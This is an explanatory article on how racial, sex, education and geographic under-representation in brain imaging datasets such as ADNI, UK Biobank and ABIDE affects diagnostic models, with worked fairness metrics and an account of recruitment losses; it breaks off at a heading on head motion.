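# Under-represented groups in brain imaging datasets and the accuracy of diagnostic models

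## Brain scans, diagnostic models and under-represented groups

A diagnostic model for brain scans is a computer program that estimates, from images of a person's brain, how likely that person is to have a condition such as Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia or autism. Researchers train the model on scans of people whose diagnosis they already know. Most of those people are research volunteers, who differ overall from the patients whom doctors might later want to scan. A group is under-represented when its share of a dataset is well below its share of the people on whom doctors would use the model. The group may be defined by race, sex, age, education or country. Researchers disagree about how often models make more mistakes with under-represented groups, and about why this happens when it does.

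Five collections of scans recur in this research. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has enrolled more than 2,400 volunteers in the United States and Canada since 2004, according to Weiner's *ADNI* (2025). The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS), which began at Washington University in St. Louis, consists of four free datasets on ageing and dementia, described in *Centralized Review of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias Biomedical Repositories* (Jis, Chen and colleagues, 2026). UK Biobank recruited half a million adults in Britain aged 40 to 69. In July 2025 it announced that it had scanned 100,000 of them, and that memory clinics across the UK now analyse brain scans with methods developed from its data. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study recruited nine- and ten-year-olds in 21 American cities, mainly through schools, according to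 *Parental Education, Household Income, Race, and Children's Working Memory*. The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) pools scans of people with and without autism from many research sites.

### What an MRI scan records

Most diagnostic models use structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which produces a three-dimensional picture of anatomy. The scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and picks up the faint signals that hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, give off. In a T1-weighted scan, the most common structural type, grey matter, white matter and fluid appear in different shades, so software can measure the volume of the whole brain or of one region. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) describes a T1 scan that takes just under five minutes and divides the space in and around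 the head into about 13.6 million voxels, which are cubes one millimetre across. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, early on in the hippocampus, which memory depends on, and a T1 scan shows that loss. Ordinary ageing also shrinks the brain, so a small hippocampus alone does not establish that a person has Alzheimer's.

Functional MRI tracks brain activity by detecting the changes in blood oxygen and blood flow that follow when brain cells become active, either during a task or at rest. Researchers can work out functional connectivity from a resting scan, meaning how closely the signals in two regions rise and fall together. Diffusion MRI measures how water molecules move through white matter. Because water travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them, the scan shows the physical connections between regions. *Genome-wide association studies of brain imaging phenotypes in UK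 Biobank* explains these distinctions for readers outside the field.

### From scan to diagnosis

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has a T1 scan because of worries about her memory. Software, a radiographer or both first check the image quality. Littlejohns and colleagues describe UK Biobank's automated checks for broken equipment and for excessive head movement, which blurs the boundaries between tissues. A scan that fails may not be analysed further.

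A second program removes the skull, eyes and scalp from the image. A third aligns what is left to a template, a standard brain in standard coordinates, so that each position refers to the same structure in everyone. The order of these steps varies. According to *Telomere length and brain imaging phenotypes in UK Biobank*, the UK Biobank software aligns the image before extracting the brain. The choice of template matters for under-represented groups because templates often come from Western and mainly White participants, as Kam, Badhwar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Creating diverse and inclusive scientific practices for research datasets and dissemination*. They cite evidence that a mismatched template substantially changes the accuracy of alignment and of segmentation, the outlining of structures in the scan. Errors can therefore arise before a diagnostic model processes the data.

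Researchers can then use the scan in one of two ways. In the older method, software segments the brain and converts it into a list of numbers, such as the volume of the hippocampus, and the model receives only that list. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022) built their models for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism this way in *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*. In the other method, the model receives the whole image and learns which patterns to use. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) stripped the skull from each ADNI scan, resized the image to 256 voxels in each direction, put the brightness values on a common scale and passed the result to a neural network. They did not use the template at this stage and left each brain in its original position. A whole image contains far more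 information than a list of volumes, including information unrelated to disease.

Either kind of model learns from a training set of scans labelled with diagnoses, adjusting its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Researchers then judge it on a separate test set. One volunteer may have contributed several scans over the years, so Achara and colleagues made sure that nobody appeared in both sets. Otherwise, a network could do well by recognising a brain from the training set.

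Suppose the model gives the 72-year-old woman a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags her as a probable case of Alzheimer's disease, but at 0.8 it does not. A lower threshold catches more patients but also wrongly flags more healthy people.

### What the diagnostic labels mean

Alzheimer's datasets usually sort people into three categories. A cognitively normal person performs as expected for their age. A person with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) has a measurable problem, usually with memory, but still manages daily life independently. A person in the third category, which many papers call "AD", has dementia (a decline severe enough to interfere with daily life) that a clinician believes is caused by Alzheimer's disease.

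*The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024) gives ADNI's original rules for classifying participants, which combined the person's own complaints, a clinician's rating of severity and test scores. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of general cognition, normal and MCI participants both had to score between 24 and 30 and participants with dementia between 20 and 26, so the ranges overlap. The memory test asked people to recall a paragraph after a delay, and its cut-off depended on schooling. A score of 6 out of 25 counted as normal for somebody with 12 years of education and as impaired for somebody with 16. This adjustment is sensible because schooling affects test scores, but it builds an assumption about how education relates to memory into the diagnostic label.

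ADNI later added positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which use a radioactive tracer to reveal amyloid, a protein whose build-up is a defining feature of Alzheimer's disease. About 25 per cent of the participants with mild dementia and 45 per cent of those with MCI had no sign of amyloid, while more than a third of the normal group had some. Aisen and colleagues take the missing amyloid as proof that the clinical assessments behind these labels were inaccurate even at expert centres.

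A model that perfectly reproduces clinicians' diagnostic labels also reproduces their mistakes. If clinicians misdiagnose one group more often, testing the model against their labels can make it look more or less fair than it is. Wang and colleagues are optimistic about what careful training can achieve, but they name unequal rates of misdiagnosis as a source of bias that it cannot remove.

### Measuring accuracy in two groups

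An invented example shows how the common measures work. A model scores each of 240 people's probability of Alzheimer's disease as 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Group B is the smaller of the two groups.

| Model's score | Group A, Alzheimer's | Group A, normal | Group B, Alzheimer's | Group B, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (flag) | 72 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 (flag) | 20 | 20 | 3 | 6 |
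| 0.1 (no flag) | 8 | 72 | 2 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 10 | 30 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients whom the model flags. It is 92 per cent in group A (92 of 100) and 80 per cent in group B (8 of 10). Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model does not flag. It is 72 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B (21 of 30).

Both figures change with the threshold, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Group B has 10 × 30 = 300 possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person. The patient scores higher in 198 pairs and ties in 75, so the AUC is (198 + 37.5) / 300, or 0.785. The same calculation for group A gives 0.884.

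Calibration is how closely a model's scores match the actual rates of disease. Of the 80 people in group A who scored 0.9, 72 have the disease, which is 90 per cent, and the lower scores match equally well. In group B, only 5 of the 8 people who scored 0.9 have it, or 63 per cent. A doctor who read 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of disease would be too confident that a patient from group B was ill.

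Two further measures reduce the comparison to a single number, ideally zero. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of people the model flags, whether or not they are ill. Here the model flags 120 of 200 people in group A (60 per cent) and 17 of 40 in group B (42.5 per cent), a difference of 17.5 percentage points. This measure can mislead badly in diagnosis. Half of group A is ill but only a quarter of group B, so a model that made no mistakes would have a larger difference, of 25 points. The equalised odds difference avoids this problem by comparing patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people. It is usually the larger of two gaps, one in sensitivity (12 points here) and one in the rate of false alarms among healthy people (28 against 30 per cent, or 2 points). The equalised odds difference here is therefore 12 points, and for a model that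 made no mistakes it would be zero.

The reliability of these figures depends on how many patients they are based on. Group B has only ten patients, so one more correct answer would raise its sensitivity from 80 to 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 8 out of 10 runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, which includes group A's 92. This table alone is therefore not enough to conclude with confidence that the model is less sensitive in group B.

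### Race and ethnicity in these data

Race and ethnicity are social categories, and most brain imaging datasets record whichever ones the participant chose on a form. Lang, Gerold and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors*, describe race as a sociopolitical construct that does not map onto genetic ancestry, though researchers often use it as a stand-in for ancestry. The categories also differ between studies. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* found that only 10 per cent of the published articles it reviewed reported race and 4 per cent reported ethnicity. One article described its sample as 70 per cent "Caucasian" and did not describe the other 30 per cent.

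The categories can still correlate with real differences in people's lives, and some of those differences may affect the brain. In the sample of 6,505 ABCD children analysed in *Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness*, 9 per cent of the Black children lived in households with an income below $5,000 a year, compared with 1 per cent of the White children. The Black children also lived in less advantaged neighbourhoods and experienced more racial discrimination. In *Responsible use of population neuroscience data*, an editorial on the use of ABCD data, Brown, Garavan and colleagues (2024) therefore advise researchers not to use race alone as a proxy for such experiences, but to measure family circumstances, schooling, neighbourhood and discrimination directly.

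Achara and colleagues trained networks to tell from a brain scan whether a person was male or female, and Black or White, and the networks did so with high accuracy in three datasets. Deleting the race column from a spreadsheet therefore does not hide race from a model that receives the whole image. The finding does not make race a biological type, because a network can use anything that accompanies the category in a given dataset. Candidates include past illness, the effects of poverty and possibly the scanner.

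### Scarcity, performance gaps and their causes

Counting can show whether a group is under-represented in a dataset, but only if the dataset records the relevant characteristic and is compared with the right population. A dataset could match the United States census and still under-represent groups treated at a clinic in Detroit or Lagos.

A group's scarcity in a dataset does not by itself determine whether the model does worse on that group. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a basic neural network for Alzheimer's disease had a lower AUC for people over 80, who were not the smallest age group. For autism, a more carefully prepared combination of models showed no statistically significant difference between the sexes, although only 13 per cent of the ABIDE participants were female. However, its AUC was just 0.63, so it did not perform well for either sex. Such comparisons are often hard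 to make because a group that is scarce in the training set is usually scarce in the test set too.

A diagnostic model can be less accurate for one group for reasons other than under-representation. Patients from that group may have been scanned at an earlier, subtler stage of the disease, their diagnoses may be less reliable, or their hospital may use a different scanner. Comparing accuracy across groups cannot separate these causes from the effect of having few training scans from a group. To isolate that effect, researchers have to train the same model several times on different mixes of people, keeping the total number of scans and the share of people with the disease constant, and test every version on the same set of scans.

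## Who appears in brain imaging datasets

Researchers have counted participants most carefully in Alzheimer's disease research, but even there they started late. According to *Paving the way for Alzheimer's disease prevention*, which covers open MRI databases up to May 2022, no earlier systematic review had fully described who was in them. Three later surveys all find a large White majority, although they differ in whether they counted published studies, individual patients or whole datasets.

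### Studies, patients and datasets

Lim, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA*, searched PubMed for Alzheimer's studies that had scanned people in the United States. They retrieved 34,336 articles, read 11,871 in full and kept 2,464. Of these, 719 gave the race or ethnicity of their own participants. The median share of participants was 88.9 per cent for White people, 7.3 per cent for Black people and 3.4 per cent for Hispanic people. The medians for Asian American, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial participants were all zero, which means that for each of these groups, at least half of the studies that gave a figure had no participants from that group.

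The averages are considerably higher than the medians, at 14.7 per cent Black and 14.9 per cent Hispanic. Lim and colleagues prefer the median because a minority of studies recruited mainly from these groups and raise the average. Many of the existing scans of Black and Hispanic Americans therefore come from a small number of specialised projects.

The White median hardly moved over time. It was 89.5 per cent in studies published up to 2017 and 88.5 per cent in those from 2018 to 2022, although older Americans as a whole were becoming more diverse. The Hispanic median stayed at 3.4 per cent. The Black median rose from 5.6 to 8.3 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a lower starting point of 3.39 per cent, but in its table that figure belongs to Hispanic participants.)

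The other 1,745 articles did not report race but named the larger dataset they had used. About 70 per cent of them used ADNI, and ten datasets supplied the data for 94 per cent. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, cite a review by Borchert and colleagues in which about 71 per cent of 255 studies applying AI to brain scans also used ADNI. Many models are therefore trained on data that include few people from the groups that are scarce in ADNI.

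In *Understanding ethnic diversity in open dementia neuroimaging data sets*, Heng and Rittman (2023) of the University of Cambridge counted dementia patients by ethnicity. They found 64 databases through online research platforms, individual repositories and journal articles, but could use only 19. The rest had no ethnicity data, or covered only healthy people, other diagnoses or inherited forms of dementia. The usable databases contained 20,547 White, 1,958 Black and 1,211 Asian patients with dementia. Nearly all the Black patients (roughly 1,845) came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from research centres across the United States.

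Heng and Rittman then calculated how many patients a study would need to detect differences between ethnic groups. If a brain measurement differs between two groups by half a standard deviation, a study needs 86 patients from each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs 2,103 from each, which is more than all the Black patients in the 19 databases together. This comparison is optimistic because it treats the databases as one pool, although their scanners and protocols differ and correcting for that is difficult.

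In the third survey, Singhal and colleagues asked five chatbots for Alzheimer's datasets in March and April 2025 and checked the answers by hand. Of 86 suggestions, 24 were finished, relevant and open to researchers, at least after registration. Twelve of the 24 gave no information on ethnicity. In nine of the other twelve, more than 80 per cent of participants were White. The exceptions include J-ADNI, a Japanese study whose participants are all Asian, and BrainLat, whose participants are all Hispanic or Latino.

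The chatbots missed OASIS-3, the largest OASIS imaging dataset, and several cohorts designed to recruit diverse volunteers, such as the Health and Aging Brain Study – Health Disparities. The survey is therefore a better guide to the datasets a newcomer would find than to all those that exist. Its percentages for world regions add up to 114, so it is safer to use the count, which shows that 16 of the 24 datasets come mainly from the United States.

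### Six datasets side by side

The make-up of a single dataset is hard to state because most papers describe only the people whose scans they used. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists only White and Black participants in its samples from ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project (HCP), which scanned healthy young adults in the United States. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) uses part of HCP and part of ABCD, and describes White Americans as heavily dominant in both.

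The table lists the sample used for each row. The UK Biobank row describes people with dementia in the whole cohort, whether or not they had a scan. The ABIDE figure comes from the study by Wang and colleagues described earlier. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Dataset | Sample described | Race and ethnicity | Female | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 2,482 people, from the first phase to early ADNI4 (Aisen and colleagues) | 87.9% White, 7.8% Black, 2.6% Asian; 5.0% Hispanic, recorded separately | 48.1% | Mean 72.9, range 50–91 | US and Canada |
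| OASIS-3 | 1,093 White and Black people (Avci and colleagues) | 84.7% White, 15.3% Black | 55.6% | Mean 72.4 | US (St. Louis) |
| HCP | 998 White and Black people (Avci and colleagues) | 83.2% White, 16.8% Black | 54.4% | Mean 29.1 | US |
| ABCD | 5,351 children (Li and colleagues) | White children by far the largest group | – | 9–11 | US |
| UK Biobank | 2,778 people with dementia (Heng and Rittman) | 95.5% White, 1.4% Black, 1.4% Asian, 0.3% mixed | 54.7% | Mean 64.7 | UK |
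| ABIDE | Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues | – | 13% | – | Several, mainly in North America and Europe |

Published figures for ADNI vary more than those for any other dataset here. Aisen and colleagues report that 93.0 per cent of participants were White in ADNI1, which began in 2004, compared with 78.3 per cent in ADNI3, which began in 2016, and 56.2 per cent of the first 50 people in ADNI4. The Black share rose from 4.8 per cent in ADNI1 to 15.2 per cent in ADNI3. *Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials*, written during ADNI3, gives figures of 89 per cent White and 5 per cent Black for the whole sample. Lim and colleagues give 84.3 per cent White across all phases, but count only non-Hispanic White people. They also cite a later ADNI publication that gives 79.3 per cent White.

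At the other extreme, Avci and colleagues report a White share of 94.8 per cent. They excluded everyone who was neither White nor Black, but this explains only part of the figure, since the same exclusion would raise the White share in the full ADNI table to just 92 per cent. Their subset probably draws more heavily on the earlier phases. A reader who knows only that a model was trained on ADNI therefore cannot tell whether Black volunteers provided one in twenty of its training scans or one in seven.

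The overall shares also don't show how many of those volunteers were ill. Only 17 per cent of ADNI's participants had dementia when they joined. About 14 of the 337 dementia patients in the phases up to ADNI2 were Black, based on Heng and Rittman's percentages. That is only a few more than the ten patients in the hypothetical group B above, and researchers have to divide those 14 between a training set and a test set.

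### The choice of reference population

How representative NACC appears depends considerably on the reference population. Black people make up 9.2 per cent of its patients with dementia. Heng and Rittman compare this with the 2021 census figure of 13.6 per cent for the United States, and the NACC share is about a third lower than the census figure.

That census figure includes children and young adults, who rarely develop dementia. According to the census report that Lim and colleagues cite, Americans aged 65 and over are 76 per cent non-Hispanic White, 9 per cent Black, 9 per cent Hispanic and 5 per cent Asian. The share of Black patients in NACC almost exactly matches the share of Black people in this age group.

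But the risk of Alzheimer's disease differs by race and ethnicity. Lim and colleagues cite estimates that 13.8 per cent of Black Americans over 65 have the disease, compared with 12.2 per cent of Hispanic and 10.3 per cent of non-Hispanic White Americans. Out of 1,000 older Americans, about 12 of the 90 who are Black have it, as do about 78 of the 760 who are non-Hispanic White. Adding the remaining groups gives roughly 106 patients, of whom nearly 12 per cent are Black and 10 per cent Hispanic. Compared with these shares, NACC again has about a fifth too few Black patients.

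The estimates of risk are uncertain. Lim and colleagues also cite a finding that Black Americans are twice as likely as non-Hispanic White Americans to develop Alzheimer's disease, and that Hispanic Americans are one and a half times as likely. If those ratios are correct, about 16 per cent of new patients would be Black.

For a hospital that wants to use a model, its own patients are a more immediate reference population than patients nationally. If 40 per cent of the people at a memory clinic are Black, a dataset that perfectly matched the national patient population would have less than a third of the clinic's share of Black patients. Such mismatches are plausible. In *Brain imaging‐derived phenotypes in an ethnically and socio‐economically diverse memory clinic population*, Belessiotis‐Richards, Leech and colleagues (2025) studied scans from a clinic population in South London. A model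 trained on UK Biobank and used for these patients would have learned from very few people who were not White.

The same choice of comparison population affects how representative the six datasets in the table appear. In ADNI as a whole, 7.8 per cent of participants are Black, which is slightly below the 9 per cent of older Americans who are Black and clearly below the share among people with Alzheimer's disease. ADNI's share of Hispanic and Asian participants is only about half that of the older American population. ADNI3 on its own has a higher share of Black participants than either population.

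OASIS-3 draws on the Knight Alzheimer Disease Research Center in St. Louis, whose wider imaging collection Hoagey, McKay and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset*. Of the 1,643 people in that collection, 14.9 per cent are Black. This is well above the share among older Americans and, according to Hoagey and colleagues, meets or exceeds estimates for the St. Louis area. But the collection has only ten Asian participants, so a St. Louis sample that represents one group well can be almost useless for testing a model on another.

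UK Biobank under-represents Asian and Black people. In the 2021 census for England and Wales, 81.7 per cent of people were White, 9.3 per cent Asian and 4.0 per cent Black. Among UK Biobank participants with dementia, the shares were 95.5, 1.4 and 1.4 per cent. The gap would be somewhat smaller if the comparison accounted for age, because older residents are more often White than younger ones.

HCP represents Black people fairly well on the only comparison its figures allow. They make up 16.8 per cent of its Black and White participants, compared with 15.2 per cent of Black and White people in the US census. The natural comparison for ABCD is with American children, slightly fewer than half of whom are non-Hispanic White, so even a modest majority of non-Hispanic White children in a training set would exceed their national share.

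### Sex, education, income and place

Men and women appear in similar numbers in most of these datasets. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging*, which covers 408 American MRI papers from 2010 to 2020, found that 51 per cent of participants were male and 49 per cent female in the papers that reported sex. In the brain injury studies, however, only 28 per cent of participants were female, although women and girls account for about 41 per cent of medical visits for brain injury in the United States. ABIDE also has far too few female participants compared with the general population, but the gap is smaller compared with people diagnosed with autism, most of whom are male.

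An even split between men and women can also be the wrong target. ADNI is 48 per cent female, but women are a clear majority of Americans with Alzheimer's disease. A balanced total can also hide a difference in the proportion of women between patients and healthy volunteers. In the Knight collection, Hoagey and colleagues found that women made up 59 per cent of the people without cognitive impairment but 47 per cent of those with it. A model trained on such data could gain a little accuracy by treating male anatomy as a sign of disease.

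Education is the most lopsided characteristic that these datasets regularly record. ADNI's participants average 16.1 years of schooling, about what it takes to complete an American university degree. *Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials* reports that only 15 per cent had 12 years or fewer, a far smaller share than among older Americans in general. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* reports a similar average, 15.8 years, in a sample of 1,078 people from OASIS-3.

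The share of Black participants tripled between ADNI1 and ADNI3, but people with less schooling did not become better represented. Average education rose from 15.5 to 16.4 years, and the least educated participant had 4 years of school in ADNI1 but 10 in ADNI3. A model could thus look adequate for Black participants in ADNI3 and still be untested on Black patients who left school early. According to *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core*, ADNI4 now counts people as under-represented because of low education or rural residence as well as ethnic background.

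Income is harder to assess, because few of the surveys cover it. Lim and colleagues cite several studies in which volunteers in large health databases had higher incomes, lived in less deprived areas and took fewer medicines than the general population.

Singhal and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that more than 60 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease live in low- and middle-income countries. Yet Nigeria is the only African country that contributed to any of their 24 datasets, and Japan and Israel are the only Asian ones. None of the datasets recorded whether participants lived in the countryside or a city.

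In *Representation in Brain Imaging Research*, Oyeniran, Sintu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,549 MRI and PET studies that scanned 62,510 people in Quebec over three decades. Researchers carried out 92.7 per cent of the studies in Montreal, and most of the province's regions barely appear. Some participants may have travelled from elsewhere, since the survey used the location of the scanner rather than the person's home.

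### Missing and merged categories

All these comparisons rest on the minority of papers and datasets that record race at all. The reporting rate varies with the journals and years that reviewers choose, but it is always low:

- Lim and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of eligible Alzheimer's imaging papers gave the race or ethnicity of their own participants.
- *A Window Into the State of the Science* puts the rate at 14.8 per cent of 919 MRI and functional MRI studies published in nine leading journals in 2019.
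- Dotson and Duarte (2020), in *Diversity in cognitive neuroscience*, found a rate of 14 per cent. Only three of the studies they reviewed had analysed results by race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.
- Goldfarb and Brown (2022), in *Diversifying participation*, found it in fewer than 4 per cent of 536 articles.

Nobody knows whether the papers that did not report race had more or less diverse samples than those that did. If researchers are more likely to report race when their sample is diverse, the median of 88.9 per cent White is too low for the field as a whole. In Quebec, race was recorded for fewer than 4 per cent of participants, and 94 per cent of those were White, compared with 81 per cent of the province's population.

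When so few papers report race, a single study can also distort the total. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* gives race for only 5,342 of 36,312 participants. Fifteen per cent of those 5,342 were Native American, but one study of 11 tribes supplied 99 per cent of them. Without that study, their share drops to 0.4 per cent.

Merged categories cause a subtler problem. Many of the papers that Lim and colleagues reviewed gave a figure only for White participants, so everyone else had to be recorded as "unknown". Only 36 per cent separated non-Hispanic White participants from White participants in general, and without this distinction a White majority may include an unknown number of Hispanic people. The US census counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, and none of the 24 datasets that Singhal and colleagues surveyed reported any such participants.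 If a model performed badly for this group, a comparison by race would not reveal it.

Merging different populations into one "Asian" category can make them look better represented than they are. Of the 1,211 Asian dementia patients in the databases that Heng and Rittman combined, about 714 were in studies from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Their data are of little help in predicting how a model would perform for a British patient whose family came from Bangladesh, or for a Vietnamese American. The same table labels Black patients "Afro-Caribbean", though most are African American.

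A better form would solve part of this problem, but some of the missing information has already been collected. HCP records its participants' race but restricts access to that data for privacy, so researchers who download only the open files cannot check whether their models' accuracy differs by race. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* covers 408 papers, of which 49 reused an existing dataset, most often HCP. Four of those 49 reported race.

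## How people are lost before the training set is made

A research team that wants a balanced dataset can still fail to get one, because people are lost at every step from recruitment to the finished training file. Some are never invited, and others decline. Some fail an eligibility test, or move too much in the scanner for their images to be usable. If one group loses more people than another at several steps, the differences multiply.

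No single study follows a cohort through all these steps. The measured losses come from separate studies of British adults, American children, autistic volunteers in Massachusetts and people who applied to join Alzheimer's drug trials, so they are better evidence of where imbalance can arise than of its total size in any one dataset.

### Invitation and consent

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people in its age range who lived within 25 miles of an assessment centre, and 5.5 per cent took part, according to *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017). Participants were more likely than non-participants to be older, female and from less deprived areas. They also smoked less and had fewer illnesses than the general population, a pattern epidemiologists call healthy volunteer selection. *Reweighting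 UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compares participants with everyone in the census who would have been eligible. In that comparison, 4.4 per cent of participants described their health as poor, against 9.3 per cent of the eligible population, even though the participants were about three and a half years older on average.

The same selection happened again when UK Biobank invited its members back for a scan. By December 2015 it had invited 33,367 people and scanned 7,334 of them (22 per cent), according to *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses*. People from minority ethnic groups made up 5.4 per cent of the cohort but 3.1 per cent of those scanned. If the invitations matched the cohort's ethnic mix, about 22 per cent of the White people invited had a scan, compared with about 13 per cent of those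 from minority groups. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because UK Biobank invites people region by region and the regions differ in their ethnic mix.

*Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) compared the 47,920 people scanned by January 2021 with the roughly 450,000 other members. Those scanned were more often White British, and they had about 1.9 times the odds of having a degree and about half the odds of having diabetes. Most differences were small. The gap in neighbourhood deprivation, for example, was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Many of the other members had never been invited for a scan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refusal.

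Healthy volunteer selection can also change what researchers learn about disease. Among members without a scan, those with coronary heart disease had slower reactions than those without it. Lyall and colleagues found the same link, only about a third as strong, among members with a scan. One plausible explanation is that the people most affected by heart disease were too ill to attend a scan. If a diagnostic model is trained on volunteers, its training data may likewise contain mainly milder cases of a disease.

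The reasons people decline are harder to measure. Lyall and colleagues suggest ill health and practical difficulties. A scan can mean a long journey and a day without pay, which matters more to a shift worker than to a retired teacher. Distrust is another reason, particularly among Black Americans. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government researchers left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men. The UK Biobank figures show how many people stayed away but do not break that number down by reason.

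Some people are never invited to take part. The ABCD study sampled children from the areas around its 21 sites, which together contained 20 per cent of Americans aged nine and ten, according to *Balancing Data Quality and Bias* (Peverill, Russell and colleagues, 2025). Within those areas, the researchers aimed for a sample that resembled the country, but they could only choose sites with the resources to run the study.

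The way a study recruits can also affect who volunteers. *Disparities by Race and Ethnicity Among Adults Recruited* examined 5,945 people screened for a trial in preclinical Alzheimer's disease, the stage before symptoms appear. Black, Hispanic and Asian volunteers tended to come through local recruitment, and White volunteers through broader efforts. A study that cut local recruitment to save money would therefore probably lose a larger share of its Black, Hispanic and Asian volunteers, who are already under-represented, than of its White volunteers.

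### Eligibility rules

In the same Alzheimer's trial, volunteers from under-represented racial and ethnic groups were more likely to be ineligible after the first screening visit, even after adjustment for other differences. Recruiting these volunteers was therefore not enough to give them an equal chance of entering the trial.

Eligibility rules in Alzheimer's drug trials suggest how people can be lost at this stage. *Diversity in Alzheimer's disease drug trials* reviewed 101 trials. About 90 per cent required a score within a set range on the Mini-Mental State Examination, 80 per cent required a caregiver to attend, 78 per cent excluded people with psychiatric illness and 71 per cent excluded people with cardiovascular disease. The caregiver rule is hard to meet for someone who lives alone or whose children cannot leave work. The cardiovascular rule may exclude some of the people most at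 risk, since *Diversity in United States Dementia Prevention Trials* lists vascular illness among the possible reasons why Black and Latino Americans develop dementia more often. However, these percentages show how common each rule was, not how many people it excluded, and drug trials tend to have stricter rules than observational cohorts such as ADNI.

Studies also exclude people because of language and disability. The ABCD study excluded children who were not proficient in English and those with severe sensory, intellectual, medical or neurological problems that would have affected their data. Kam and colleagues point out that most questionnaires in cognitive test batteries are in English and that most scanning rooms lack the equipment to accommodate people with disabilities or sensory impairments.

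The best measurement of a single eligibility rule's effect comes from autism research. Many research teams ask volunteers who already have a diagnosis to confirm it on the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a structured assessment in which an examiner scores behaviour. In *Exclusion of females in autism research*, D'Mello, Frosch and colleagues (2022) applied the ADOS cut-off to 145 verbally fluent volunteers aged 16 or over in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database, all of whom reported an earlier diagnosis. The cut-off excluded 25 of the 50 female volunteers and 18 of the 95 males, which raised the ratio of males to females from 1.9:1 to 3.1:1. A newer scoring method still excluded 41 per cent of the females and 18 per cent of the males.

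The female volunteers scored lower than the male volunteers on communication and social interaction, and about the same on repetitive behaviour. D'Mello and colleagues argue that the ADOS, which was standardised mostly on males, misses women who have learned to mask their difficulties. Some of the excluded women may also not have had autism. The study had no third assessment to help determine whether the original diagnosis or the ADOS result was correct.

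The cut-off probably explains only part of the shortage of women in ABIDE. D'Mello and colleagues found male-to-female ratios of 7.8:1 and 7.3:1 in ABIDE's two releases, after leaving out sites that had deliberately recruited only males. At MIT, the cut-off multiplied the ratio by about 1.6. If it had the same effect in ABIDE, males outnumbered females by almost five to one in the first release before anyone applied it. Earlier barriers to diagnosis and researchers' choices may each explain some of that imbalance. D'Mello and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,400 studies of the autistic brain, of which 434 included only males and four included only females.

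### Implants and hair

A few people reach the scanning centre but cannot have a scan. The magnetic field can be dangerous for people with a pacemaker or certain other implants. UK Biobank staff turned away 1,069 of the 48,989 people who came for imaging (about 2 per cent) for safety reasons. Lyall and colleagues do not break this figure down by age or ethnic group. The figure also excludes people who knew about their implant and never booked a visit.

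Hair type is a well-documented barrier to two other ways of measuring brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals through electrodes that must touch the scalp, which is difficult with thick, tightly curled hair. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp, and dark hair and skin absorb more of that light. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience Has a Race Problem* (2023), the researcher Termara Parker describes seeing EEG volunteers turned away because the cap would not fit over their hair. In a survey of about 200 EEG researchers cited in the article, around half had recorded data from fewer than five Black people in their careers.

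MRI needs neither light nor contact with the scalp, so hair texture alone does not block the signal. But large hairstyles may not fit into the equipment around the head, or may make the person uncomfortable and therefore restless, and some extensions contain metal. Researchers' accounts are the main evidence for these problems, and they do not show how many Black volunteers MRI studies lose as a result.

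### How researchers measure head motion

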